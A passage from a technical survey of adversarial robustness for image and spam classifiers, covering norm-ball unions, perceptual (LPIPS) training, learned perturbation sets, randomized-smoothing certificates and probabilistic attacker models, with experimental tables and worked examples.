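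No classifier can resist both the L-infinity and L1 attacks. After the L-infinity attack, an example labelled +1 has a strong feature that still indicates +1 and weak features that now indicate −1. An example labelled −1 has the same distribution after the L1 attack. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so accuracy averages 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing. A similar theorem covers L-infinity attacks combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

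Photographs don't follow this distribution, so the theorem shows that such a conflict is possible and experiments have to show how severe it is. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity and 7.84 in L1:

| Trained on | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Worse of the two for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
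| Both, average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If there were no conflict, one classifier could match both specialists and reach 66.2% in the last column. The max method fell five points short of that but was eight points better than the best specialist. The shortfall was much larger on handwritten digits with three norms. Specialists were 91.1% accurate against L-infinity attacks, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2, while the max method was 52.4% accurate against the worst of the three.

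Protection against each perturbation set separately also doesn't cover combinations. An attacker can use part of the perturbation budget to rotate the image and the rest to change pixels. Such combinations reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained with the max method on rotations, shifts and L-infinity perturbations from 83.8% to 62.6% on handwritten digits and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

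Mixing L-infinity with L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10 did less damage, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. A linear classifier shows why. If the full L-infinity attack lowers the margin by 2 and the full L1 attack lowers it by 3, splitting the budget equally between them lowers it by 2.5, less than the L1 attack alone. This reasoning does not apply to rotations, because they rearrange the features instead of adding to them.

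### Measuring distance in a network's features

A union needs a separate set for every kind of change. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to replace these with one set that contains every change too slight for a person to notice. They approximated human perception with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which measures how differently a neural network responds to two images.

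The calculation takes the network's internal values at every layer. At each position in a layer, these values form a vector with one entry per channel, and LPIPS scales this vector to length 1. It then divides each layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance between two images is the L2 distance between these vectors, and the perceptual set contains every image within a bound:

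$$d(x,\tilde x)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2\le\epsilon$$

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels. If the original image produces $(3,4)$, scaling to unit length gives $(0.6,0.8)$. An altered image that produces $(6,8)$ scales to the same vector, so its distance from the original is 0. One that produces $(4,3)$ scales to $(0.8,0.6)$, at a distance of 0.28. LPIPS therefore depends on the relative sizes of the features, not their overall strength.

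Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with this set in place of a norm ball. Projecting an input back into the set is difficult because a neural network defines its boundary. Laidlaw and colleagues instead search for inputs that maximize the classification loss minus a penalty, which grows once the distance exceeds $\epsilon$. The features used to compute the distance can come from the classifier or a separate network.

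They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-100, a hundred-category subset of ImageNet, against five kinds of attack that perceptual training had not used. The bending attack moves pixels smoothly, and the JPEG attack perturbs the image through its compressed form. For comparison, the table includes classifiers trained on a single norm:

| Attack | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | L2 training | Perceptual training, own features |
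|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L-infinity | 0.0% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| L2 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Bending | 0.0% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 2.4% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| Worst of the five for each image | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |

Perceptual training does slightly worse than L2 training on L2 attacks and far better on bending attacks. To explain this, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the five attacks' distances and found that they vary widely in any one norm but are similar in LPIPS. A norm ball containing all five would therefore be huge, whereas most of the attacks lie almost entirely within the perceptual set. They were new to the classifier but not far outside its training. The ImageNet-UA benchmark is a broader test of this kind.

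On CIFAR-10, perceptual training had a less clear advantage over training on several attacks. The max method, trained on all four test attacks, gave 21.4% accuracy against the worst of them and 84.0% on clean images. Perceptual training with the classifier's own features gave 21.9% and 82.4%. With a separate network's features, it gave 27.8%, but clean accuracy dropped to 71.6%. Perceptual training took a quarter as long as the max method and used none of the four attacks.

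Researchers disagree about whether the set matches human perception. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for a second each and asked whether they were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance. This is strong evidence about kinds of attack, but it averages over individual images. An earlier behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), concluded that neither pixel norms nor distance in a deep network's features fits human perception.

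LPIPS is itself a neural network's output, so attackers can search for its errors. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes a search that moves from one image towards a very different one while keeping the LPIPS distance as small as that of slight noise. It found pairs that people see as different despite the small distance. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports the opposite error, in which perturbations with an L-infinity size of at most 0.05, about 13/255, produce a large LPIPS distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes often reverse which of two images such metrics rate as closer to a third. A small LPIPS distance is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for images to look alike, although it tracks human judgement better than L2 distance does.

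### Training for a range of budgets

If only the budget is unknown, training at the largest plausible one covers all the smaller ones in principle, because smaller norm balls fit inside larger ones. However, this lowers accuracy when the attack is weak or absent. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* tries to avoid this loss with a network that takes the budget as a second input.

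Most of the network is the same for every budget. A small added component reads $\epsilon$ and produces a scale $\Gamma(\epsilon)$ and a shift $B(\epsilon)$ for each channel of the internal values $h$:

$$h\;\mapsto\;(1+\Gamma(\epsilon))\odot h+B(\epsilon)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The component adds 4.6% to the number of parameters. Training draws a budget at random, finds the worst perturbation within it, and tells the network which budget it drew:

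$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim P}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta,\epsilon),y\big)$$

This objective averages over budgets but takes the worst case within each one. The defender chooses the distribution $P$, which in these experiments gave extra weight to clean images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD:

| Training, and the budget supplied at test time | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
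|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained at 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% | 69.79% |
| Ordinary network, random budgets | 87.59% | 83.78% | 78.58% | 67.01% | 39.21% | 71.23% |
| Conditional network, true budget | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% | 74.66% |
| Conditional network, always 8/255 | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% | 73.14% |
| Conditional network, always 0 | 93.85% | 86.60% | 74.50% | 44.93% | 11.68% | 62.31% |

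The network reaches its best average only when someone gives it the true budget, which the defender is assumed not to know. A defender who always supplies 8/255 loses 6.4 points of clean accuracy but still does better at every budget than an ordinary network trained at 8/255. Underestimating the budget hurts performance far more. The paper leaves inferring the budget from the input to future work.

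The network also handled budgets between those used in training. When the defender supplied 8/255, it was 64.0% accurate at 5/255, 57.6% at 6/255 and 51.4% at 7/255, about three to four points better than the ordinary network trained at 8/255. The gains do not hold on every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the larger of two conditional networks was 21.82% accurate at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for an ordinary network of the same design trained at that budget.

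### How the remedies fare when the attacker is unknown

Wider sets make it harder to cope with an unknown attack method because they are harder to search. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, the L-infinity-trained digit classifier was 66.9% accurate under their gradient-based L1 attack but 15.0% accurate under an L1 attack that doesn't use gradients. The classifier had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about 0.3. A black pixel gives no gradient until it crosses that threshold, so a gradient search can't identify which pixels are worth changing. Classifiers trained on all three norms also learned to ignore low pixel values, and their training loss fell partly because the attacks used in training had stopped working.

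Similarly, perceptual training improves robustness to several narrower attacks without making the classifier robust across the perceptual set it trains on. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 classifier using two methods of searching that set, with the same bound for both. Accuracy fell to 26.6% under one method and 9.8% under the other. On ImageNet-100, the stronger method reduced the best classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

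Mangal and colleagues formalise why a proof for a whole norm ball also covers an unknown distribution within it. The attacker can assign each input any distribution over perturbations in the ball, and the classifier's accuracy is still at least the share of clean inputs that it classifies correctly with a certificate. The theorem assumes that the true label is constant within each ball and that inputs with different labels are at least $2\epsilon$ apart. The same reasoning would work for a union or a perceptual set, but the training methods described here have test results, not certificates. Training over a distribution of budgets $P$ doesn't change this, because the defender chooses $P$ and the attacker can always use the largest budget.

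None of these remedies uses examples of past attacks. A defender with an archive of disguised spam still has to decide which norms to combine or which features to compare. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such an archive can still be valuable, depending on who moves first. If the attack procedure does not depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and retrain. If the attacker adjusts the procedure to each new model, the distribution changes each time. Dai and colleagues propose studying defences that keep adapting as the defender learns of new attacks, though the first attack of each new kind may still succeed.

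When the attacker's perturbation set is unknown, choosing a wider set reduces the chance of leaving out the attacker's perturbation but can't eliminate it. Unions leave out mixtures of their members, the perceptual set leaves out visible stickers, and training on budgets up to 8/255 doesn't cover larger ones. Variation regularisation, which limits how much a network's features differ between perturbations of the same input, also starts from a set that the defender picks. Some attackers have no original input to measure changes from. Spammers compose images from scratch to get past filters, so no set of changes to a legitimate image, however wide, describes what they may send.

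## Learning perturbations from data

A defender who has examples of altered inputs can learn the perturbation set from them instead of defining it with a norm or a perceptual distance. This is useful for changes such as fog, different lighting and graffiti on a road sign, which are easy to photograph but very hard to describe with a formula.

Training against a perturbation set that doesn't suit the task can also lower accuracy. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested classifiers on ImageNet-C, a copy of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption such as snow, blur and JPEG compression. An ordinary network was 39.2% accurate on the corrupted images, while a network of the same design trained against L-infinity attacks was 29.1% accurate. Part of this gap reflects the second network's accuracy on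 uncorrupted images, which was about 15 points lower.

### A perturbation set built from pairs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, start from pairs $(x,\tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ is an altered version of $x$, such as the same photograph with fog. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that consists of three neural networks:

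- The encoder takes both images and outputs a Gaussian distribution $q$ over latent codes. A latent code $z$ is a list of numbers that describes the change from $x$ to $\tilde x$.
- The prior network takes only $x$ and outputs another Gaussian over codes, with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviations $s(x)$.
- The decoder $g$ takes a code and $x$, and produces an altered image $g(z,x)$.

Training maximises

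$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|\tilde x,x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\,|\,z,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|\tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the altered image. The second keeps the encoder's codes close to those the prior network predicts from $x$ alone. Without the second term, the encoder could put the codes for fog anywhere, and the defender would not know which region of codes to search for a new image.

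After training, the defender drops the encoder and defines the perturbation set as everything the decoder produces from a ball of codes:

$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\big\{g(\mu(x)+s(x)\odot u,\;x)\;:\;\|u\|_2\le\epsilon\big\}$$

Suppose $u$ has two entries, one for fog density and one for blur, and $\epsilon=5$. The set then includes an image with fog 3 and blur 4, whose code has size 5, but not one with 4 of each. Real codes have hundreds of entries, few of which have such a simple meaning.

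To choose $\epsilon$, Wong and Kolter encode pairs held out from training and measure how many standard deviations each code lies from the prior mean. They set $\epsilon$ to the largest value, because they consider a set that is too large safer than one that is too small. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this gave a radius of 28.

Both main defences then work with little change. PGD searches over $u$ instead of the pixels, taking gradients through both the classifier and the decoder. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the code and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the decoded images.

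### What the theorems assume

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a learned set should have. It has the *necessary subset* property for a pair, with error $\delta$, if it contains an image $x'$ within distance $\delta$ of the real altered image $\tilde x$. It has the *sufficient likelihood* property if the density of $\tilde x$, averaged over random codes from the ball, is at least some stated level. If a set contains foggy images but random codes almost never produce them, it can have the first property without the second. An attack that searches the set could still find those images.

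Their theorems assume that the networks output Gaussians with independent entries, and that training has reached a given reconstruction error and KL divergence for the pair in question. Let $E$ be the average squared reconstruction error over the encoder's Gaussian. The central region holding a share $1-\alpha$ of this Gaussian must contain at least one code with an error of at most $E/(1-\alpha)$, since otherwise the average would exceed $E$. With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, some code in the central half has an error of at most $2E$. The KL divergence limits how far that code can lie from the prior mean, which gives the radius of the ball needed to contain it.

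The guarantee for random draws is much weaker. It bounds their average squared error by $HE/(1-\alpha)$, where $H$ grows exponentially with the KL divergence. The average divergence for the CIFAR-10 set was 69, which makes $H$ at least $e^{69}$, or about $10^{30}$. The bound is useless at that size, so the evidence for the set is its measured mean squared error, which was 0.005 for the best code found and 0.029 for random codes.

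Even the smaller mean squared error, 0.005, corresponds to an L2 distance of nearly 4 over 3,072 pixel values that run from 0 to 1. That is more than twice the largest L2 distance possible under the usual limit of 8/255 per value. A classifier could therefore label the decoder's version of a foggy photograph correctly and still misclassify the photograph itself.

The theorems also don't limit what else the set contains. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function whose average tends to zero while a narrow spike in it grows without limit. Similarly, a decoder could be accurate for almost all codes but produce an unrecognisable image for one, which a search for high loss might well find.

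### Corruptions and lighting

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption at the highest severity, which gave 600,000 corrupted training images. They tested robustness within radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain the codes of about a quarter, half and three quarters of the corrupted images.

| Training | Clean | 12 known corruptions | 3 held-out corruptions | Attack, radius 2.7 | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
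|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random draws from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

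At radius 3.9, adversarial training on the learned set gives 66.1% robust accuracy, compared with 37.2% for training directly on the corrupted images. Training on random draws from the set accounts for most of this gain. Searching for the worst code helps more at radius 10.2, where it adds 12 percentage points.

The attacks in the last three columns all come from the decoder that supplied the training images, so robust accuracy is measured only on perturbations in the learned set. The classifier trained on the original corrupted images was never trained on the decoder's output, and unfamiliar artefacts may partly explain its lower robust accuracy. A ball of radius 5 leaves out frost, fog, snow, glass blur and elastic distortion, so the 66.1% mostly covers changes such as JPEG compression and defocus blur.

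The held-out corruptions are a more independent test because the decoder did not produce them. Accuracy on them was 89.9% with adversarial training on the learned set and 85.0% with training on the corrupted images. However, the held-out corruptions were Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation, one from each category used in training, and they were not chosen to fool the classifier.

Wong and Kolter also learned a set of lighting changes from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Under the worst lighting within the full radius of the learned set, the adversarially trained model was 35.4% accurate, compared with 27.1% for a model trained on the photographs alone. Under the real lighting changes, it was less accurate, at 41.7% compared with 45.2%. Attacks at the full radius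 also began to cast dark shadows that hid objects, so some pixels in those images may have no label that a person could recover.

A learned perturbation set doesn't always need many examples. For handwritten digits that had been rotated, resized and moved, one altered copy of each digit gave an approximation error of 0.10, about the same as the 0.11 from unlimited new copies.

### Certificates in the space of codes

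Wong and Kolter added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3.19 to the codes and certified 39.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2. They also list 86.7% at radius 2.7, but this may be a mistake because it equals the same classifier's clean accuracy. The smoothed classifier was 65.0% accurate on the held-out corruptions, slightly worse than a classifier with ordinary training. For lighting, they certified 12.4% of pixels at a radius that contains half of the lighting changes.

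These certificates guarantee less than those for pixel noise, where the smoothing theorem applies to exactly the votes that the defender takes on a submitted image. With a learned perturbation set and noise $\eta$, the theorem applies to votes on $g(u+\eta,x)$, which the decoder $g$ computes from the clean image $x$. The defender receives only the altered image $\tilde x=g(u,x)$ and so can compute only $g(\eta,\tilde x)$, with codes measured relative to the prior mean.

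The two agree if altering an image twice has the same effect as altering it once with the sum of the two codes. Rotations nearly satisfy this, since 10 degrees followed by 5 degrees makes 15, but there is no reason to expect it of a neural decoder that adds fog and then blur. The certificate therefore shows that the vote is stable as the code changes around a known clean image, and the defender would need a further argument to extend it to submitted images. Robey instead uses learned sets in formal verification, which analyses networks directly without relying on votes over noisy copies.

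### What the examples leave out

Learning from pairs addresses the third kind of ignorance, in which the defender knows the perturbation set only through examples, but not the fourth, in which the set is unknown. If a bank trains its decoder only on smudged and faded cheques, the decoder is unlikely to produce tilted ones.

Even when the kind of change is known, the examples may not represent the attacker's choices. The pairs in these experiments showed ordinary corruptions and lighting changes. An archive of past attacks would lack the versions that an attacker designs for the new model. Searching the learned set covers some of these new versions, because the set contains mixtures and intermediate strengths absent from the data, but only as far as the decoder extrapolates correctly.

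Pairs can also be hard to collect. A spam filter's archive contains disguised emails but seldom the originals. When Wong and Kolter trained on pairs in which both images were corrupted, the error of random draws rose only from 0.029 to 0.038, but they still needed two versions of the same picture. Robey and colleagues avoided this requirement by using an image-translation network to model the differences between two datasets, such as photographs taken in different weather. Wong and Kolter describe the changes this network learned as simple.

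A learned set is a threat model that others can test, because anyone can search it for errors once the defender publishes the decoder and the radius. But the radius only has meaning for that decoder, so two papers that report accuracy at radius 3.9 with different decoders may be describing very different changes.

### Adversaries that need no pairs

A defender with no examples can train a generator using the classifier's own errors. Rusak and colleagues trained a network to turn random numbers into noise of a fixed L2 size, drawn independently for each pixel. The generator, with parameters $\phi$, tries to raise the average loss, and the classifier tries to lower it:

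$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

PGD computes a separate perturbation for each image, whereas this generator must learn one noise distribution that is harmful across all images. Rusak and colleagues mixed in samples from old generators to stop the classifier from forgetting earlier kinds of noise. They also regularly replaced the generator with one trained from scratch, in case it was stuck.

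The learned noise was much more harmful than Gaussian noise. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the median L2 size needed to cause an error was 39.0 with Gaussian noise and 15.7 with learned noise. Training against the generator raised the figure for learned noise to 95.4. But on the ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise, this training gave 47.7% accuracy, barely more than the 47.1% from training with Gaussian noise of a well-chosen standard deviation. Ordinary training gave 42.3%.

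Training a network to resist the worst noise distribution gave it little protection against perturbations chosen for each image. With an L-infinity budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, its accuracy was 28.6%, compared with 58.5% for an adversarially trained network. A generator can also take the image and its label as inputs, as in the learned adversarial channel of *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025).

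Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, use a generator for the opposite purpose, to produce noise that helps the classifier learn. The defender has to supply a list of attacks, in their case L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks, but no pairs. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks one attack at random and uses it to perturb the images.
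2. The generator makes noisy copies of the clean images, and the program makes a trial update of the classifier on these copies.
3. The program measures the trial classifier's loss on the attacked images and adjusts the generator to lower it.
4. It then updates the real classifier on the attacked images, with a penalty for giving different predictions on the clean, attacked and noisy versions.

The generator's only objective is to produce noise that reduces errors under attack when used in training, so the noise doesn't have to resemble any attack. The penalty mattered more than the learned noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst of the three attack types was 35.0% with random attacks alone, 40.6% with the penalty and plain random noise, and 41.4% with learned noise. On photographs of house numbers, learned noise added a further three points.

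The list of attacks still limits the defence. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 52.4% accurate under rotations and shifts, which were not on the list. The max method, which trains on the worst norm for each image, was slightly more accurate, at 54.3%. When Madaan and colleagues added a spatial attack to the list, the classifier's accuracy rose to 68.9%.

### Attacks as transport maps

An adversary can also alter the whole dataset at once. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker may replace the data distribution $\hat P$ with any distribution $P$, but pays a penalty for moving the data:

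$$\max_P\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[L(z)]-\lambda W^2(P,\hat P)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the classifier's loss on a data point $z$, and $W^2$ is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared L2 distance the data must move to turn $\hat P$ into $P$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ replaces a fixed budget. Such an attack amounts to a transport map, a rule that gives every original point a destination.

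Exchanging destinations among inputs with the same label cannot reduce the best map's total squared distance. Suppose two such inputs lie at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and an attack moves them to $(3,1)$ and $(2,1)$ respectively. The squared distances are 10 and 2, a total of 12. Swapping the destinations produces the same two altered inputs, and so the same loss, but each squared distance is now 5, a total of 10. A map is called cyclically monotone if no such exchange, among any number of points, reduces the total.

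Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the best map has this property and that ordinary attacks often lack it. Gradient ascent treats each input separately, so neighbouring inputs can end at different local peaks with their destinations crossed. The attack falls short of the maximum by at least $\lambda$ times the average squared distance wasted. A very large $\lambda$ would make the search easy, but only by keeping every perturbation small.

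They propose two remedies. One alternates between gradient ascent on a batch of inputs and reassigning destinations. The other represents the map as the gradient of a convex function computed by a neural network, which guarantees cyclical monotonicity. They report better robustness than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters, and the convex network performed best overall.

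This improves the search for perturbations, but the defender still chooses how to measure their size. A slight rotation is still a large change under squared L2 distance, as it is with a norm ball. The method does not learn from what real attackers have done.

### Fitting the smoothing noise to the data

Some researchers fit the defender's noise instead of the attacker's perturbations. Standard smoothing adds equal noise to every pixel, although a classifier may tolerate far more noise in the background than on the object. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give each pixel $i$ its own standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Dividing every coordinate by its $\sigma_i$ turns the problem back into standard smoothing, so for Gaussian noise the certificate becomes

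$$\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)^2}<\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The certified region is a ball stretched along the noisier pixels. With two pixels, standard deviations of 0.25 and 1, and $p_A=0.9$, it extends 0.32 along the first axis and 1.28 along the second. An L2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into the first pixel, so the certified L2 radius is 0.32. With equal noise of 0.5 and the same $p_A$, it would be 0.64. Uneven noise therefore helps against an L2 attacker only if it raises the vote share enough to offset the lower noise on the least noisy pixel.

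Hong and colleagues tried fixed patterns with less noise at the centre, a pattern learned for the whole dataset, and patterns that a network generates for each input. The learned dataset pattern improved certified L2 accuracy modestly, while the fixed patterns lowered it on CIFAR-10. The per-input patterns gave far larger gains, certifying 68% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 2, compared with 27% for the best earlier method listed in the paper.

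Noise that depends on the input can invalidate the certificate, because the attacker can change the noise by changing the input. Suppose a base classifier labels numbers between −1 and 1 as A and all others as B. The defender uses $\sigma=0.1$ for inputs below 0.2 and $\sigma=3$ for the rest. At 0.1, essentially every noisy copy gets label A, and 100,000 votes yield a certified radius of 0.38. But at 0.2, which is within that radius, the larger noise sends most copies outside the interval, and the smoothed classifier returns B. The certificate fails because the smoothing theorem applies only when both inputs get the same noise distribution.

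Hong and colleagues recognise this danger in earlier methods, but their own proof for per-input noise assumes that the noise is chosen using the clean input and stays the same for every perturbed version. In deployment, the defender has only the submitted input, and the paper's prediction algorithm generates the noise from that. The 68% therefore describes a classifier with access to the clean image. Patterns fixed in advance for the whole dataset don't have this problem.

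The gap could be large, because their generator also shifts the noise's average, and they observed large shifts. For example, a generator could add 10 to every positive input and subtract 10 from every negative one before passing it to a classifier that only checks the sign. With $\sigma=1$, the input 0.1 would get unanimous votes and a certified radius of about 3.8, even though −0.1 gets the opposite label.

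The dual smoothing of Sun and colleagues avoids this failure because it certifies the choice of noise level as well as the label. Some earlier methods kept the level constant around an input by storing each certified region and reusing its noise level for later inputs in that region, so their answers depended on earlier inputs. For each input, the dual system instead picks a level from a short list. Each of its two certificates may fail with probability 0.05%, so the chance that either fails is at most 0.1%.

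To train the classifier that picks the level, the program certifies each training image at every level on the list, using only 100 votes, and compares the radii. It penalises a poor choice more when the radii differ greatly. If only one level gives an image a nonzero radius, choosing another loses the whole certificate, but if the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a poor choice reduces the radius by only 0.1.

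The sound version certifies far less than the per-input method of Hong and colleagues: 6.7% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2, compared with 68%. The classifiers and the form of the noise also differ, so the missing requirement may not explain the whole difference. On ImageNet, the dual system certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. Fixed noise of 0.5 certified 64.4% at radius 0.5, and fixed noise of 1.0 certified 24.0% at radius 2. The dual system's advantage is covering both radii with one classifier, whereas noise of 0.5 certified nothing at radius 2 and noise of 1.0 certified only 47.8% at radius 0.5.

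## Modelling the attacker as a probability distribution

A perturbation set defines which changes an attacker may make, but not how likely each change is. A defender often knows something about these likelihoods, for instance that most spammers add a harmless word or two and few rewrite the whole message. A distribution can represent both that knowledge and the defender's uncertainty about it.

### Why certainty about the attacker is risky

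Much of the early work on classifiers under attack treated attacker and defender as players in a game. Such games usually assume common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the other's aims and options. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object to this assumption because attackers try to hide that information. As *Adversarial classification* (2018) points out, a defender with common knowledge could work out which attack the attacker will choose, and would give it a probability of 1 and all others 0.

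An invented spam filter shows what can go wrong. Suppose 40% of emails are spam, and the word "agenda" appears in 30% of legitimate emails and 5% of unaltered spam. Spammers can add the word to look legitimate, and the defender believes that they do so with probability $q$. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an email is spam:

| Defender's belief $q$ | Email contains "agenda" | Email does not |
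|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 31% |
| 1 | 69% | 0% |

Adding the word works very well against a defender who is sure that nobody adds it. But a defender who is sure that every spammer adds it will treat any email without it as legitimate, whatever else the email contains, so spammers can get through by leaving the word out. An intermediate belief avoids both problems. The first mistake is common because ordinary filters are designed without an attacker in mind. When Rios Insua and colleagues added one such word to each spam email, a standard filter's accuracy fell from 89% to 76%, and the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%.

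The defender still needs a reason for choosing one value of $q$ over another. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, derive the distribution from the attacker's decision. They assume that the attacker picks the change with the highest expected gain, given the attacker's beliefs about how the classifier will respond. The defender doesn't know the gains or the beliefs, so they draw plausible values for both, work out the attacker's best attack, and repeat. The resulting attacks form a distribution over altered inputs.

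To classify an input $x'$, the defender simulates clean inputs and attacks on them, keeps the clean inputs whose attacked versions come close to $x'$, and averages the classifier's predictions for the inputs it kept. Gallego and colleagues apply this method to malware described by 76 yes-or-no features. Changing up to four of these features had cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 69% to 42%.

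The attacker's beliefs are the hardest part to model because they concern the defender, whose choices depend on beliefs about the attacker, which creates an infinite regress. Gallego and colleagues stop the regress by centring the attacker's beliefs on the classifier's own predictions and adding some variance. The accuracy of the distribution depends on guesses like this one.

### Searching for the worst distribution

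Researchers working on images took up distributions for another reason, to search a known perturbation set more thoroughly. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, were concerned that training on a single attack method leaves a classifier weak against others. One published defence they tested was 70.85% accurate under 20-step PGD but 37.45% under an attack on its internal features with the same L-infinity budget.

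Their method, adversarial distributional training, looks for a harmful distribution $p$ around each image instead of one harmful point:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{p}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)\Big\}$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how spread out the distribution is. Without it, the maximizing distribution would put all its probability on the worst perturbation, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training.

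Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, start from the worst-case loss and rewrite it as a maximum over probability densities. They derive the form of the best density:

$$p^\star(\delta)=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-\mu}{\gamma}\Big)$$

Each perturbation gets a probability density proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds a threshold $\mu$, and perturbations below the threshold get zero. The constant $\gamma$ makes the total equal 1. As $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero, the threshold rises towards the maximum loss and the density narrows to a point.

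Suppose a set contains just three perturbations, with losses of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5. With an entropy term, the best distribution gives each a probability proportional to $e^{L/\lambda}$. The two approaches then produce these distributions:

| Rule | Loss 2.0 | Loss 1.9 | Loss 0.5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst point only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Entropy, $\lambda=0.1$ | 73% | 27% | 0% | 1.97 |
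| Entropy, $\lambda=1$ | 47% | 43% | 10% | 1.80 |
| Threshold, $\mu=1.5$ | 56% | 44% | 0% | 1.96 |
| Threshold, $\mu=0$ | 45% | 43% | 11% | 1.79 |

A spread-out distribution also trains the classifier on the second perturbation, which another attack might have found. However, its average loss is lower than the true worst case, because a density always gives some probability to points near the maximum, where the loss is usually lower. Robey and colleagues present their version as equivalent to the worst case, but the two are equal only in the limit as the density concentrates at the maximum, unless the loss is flat around it.

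Neither distribution is easy to compute for an image. Dong and colleagues approximate theirs with a separate Gaussian for each pixel value, squeezed to fit the budget, and adjust its means and standard deviations by gradient steps. Robey and colleagues set the threshold to zero and draw samples with a noisy version of PGD, known as Langevin sampling:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{proj}_\Delta\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)+\sqrt{2\alpha T}\,\xi\big)\Big)$$

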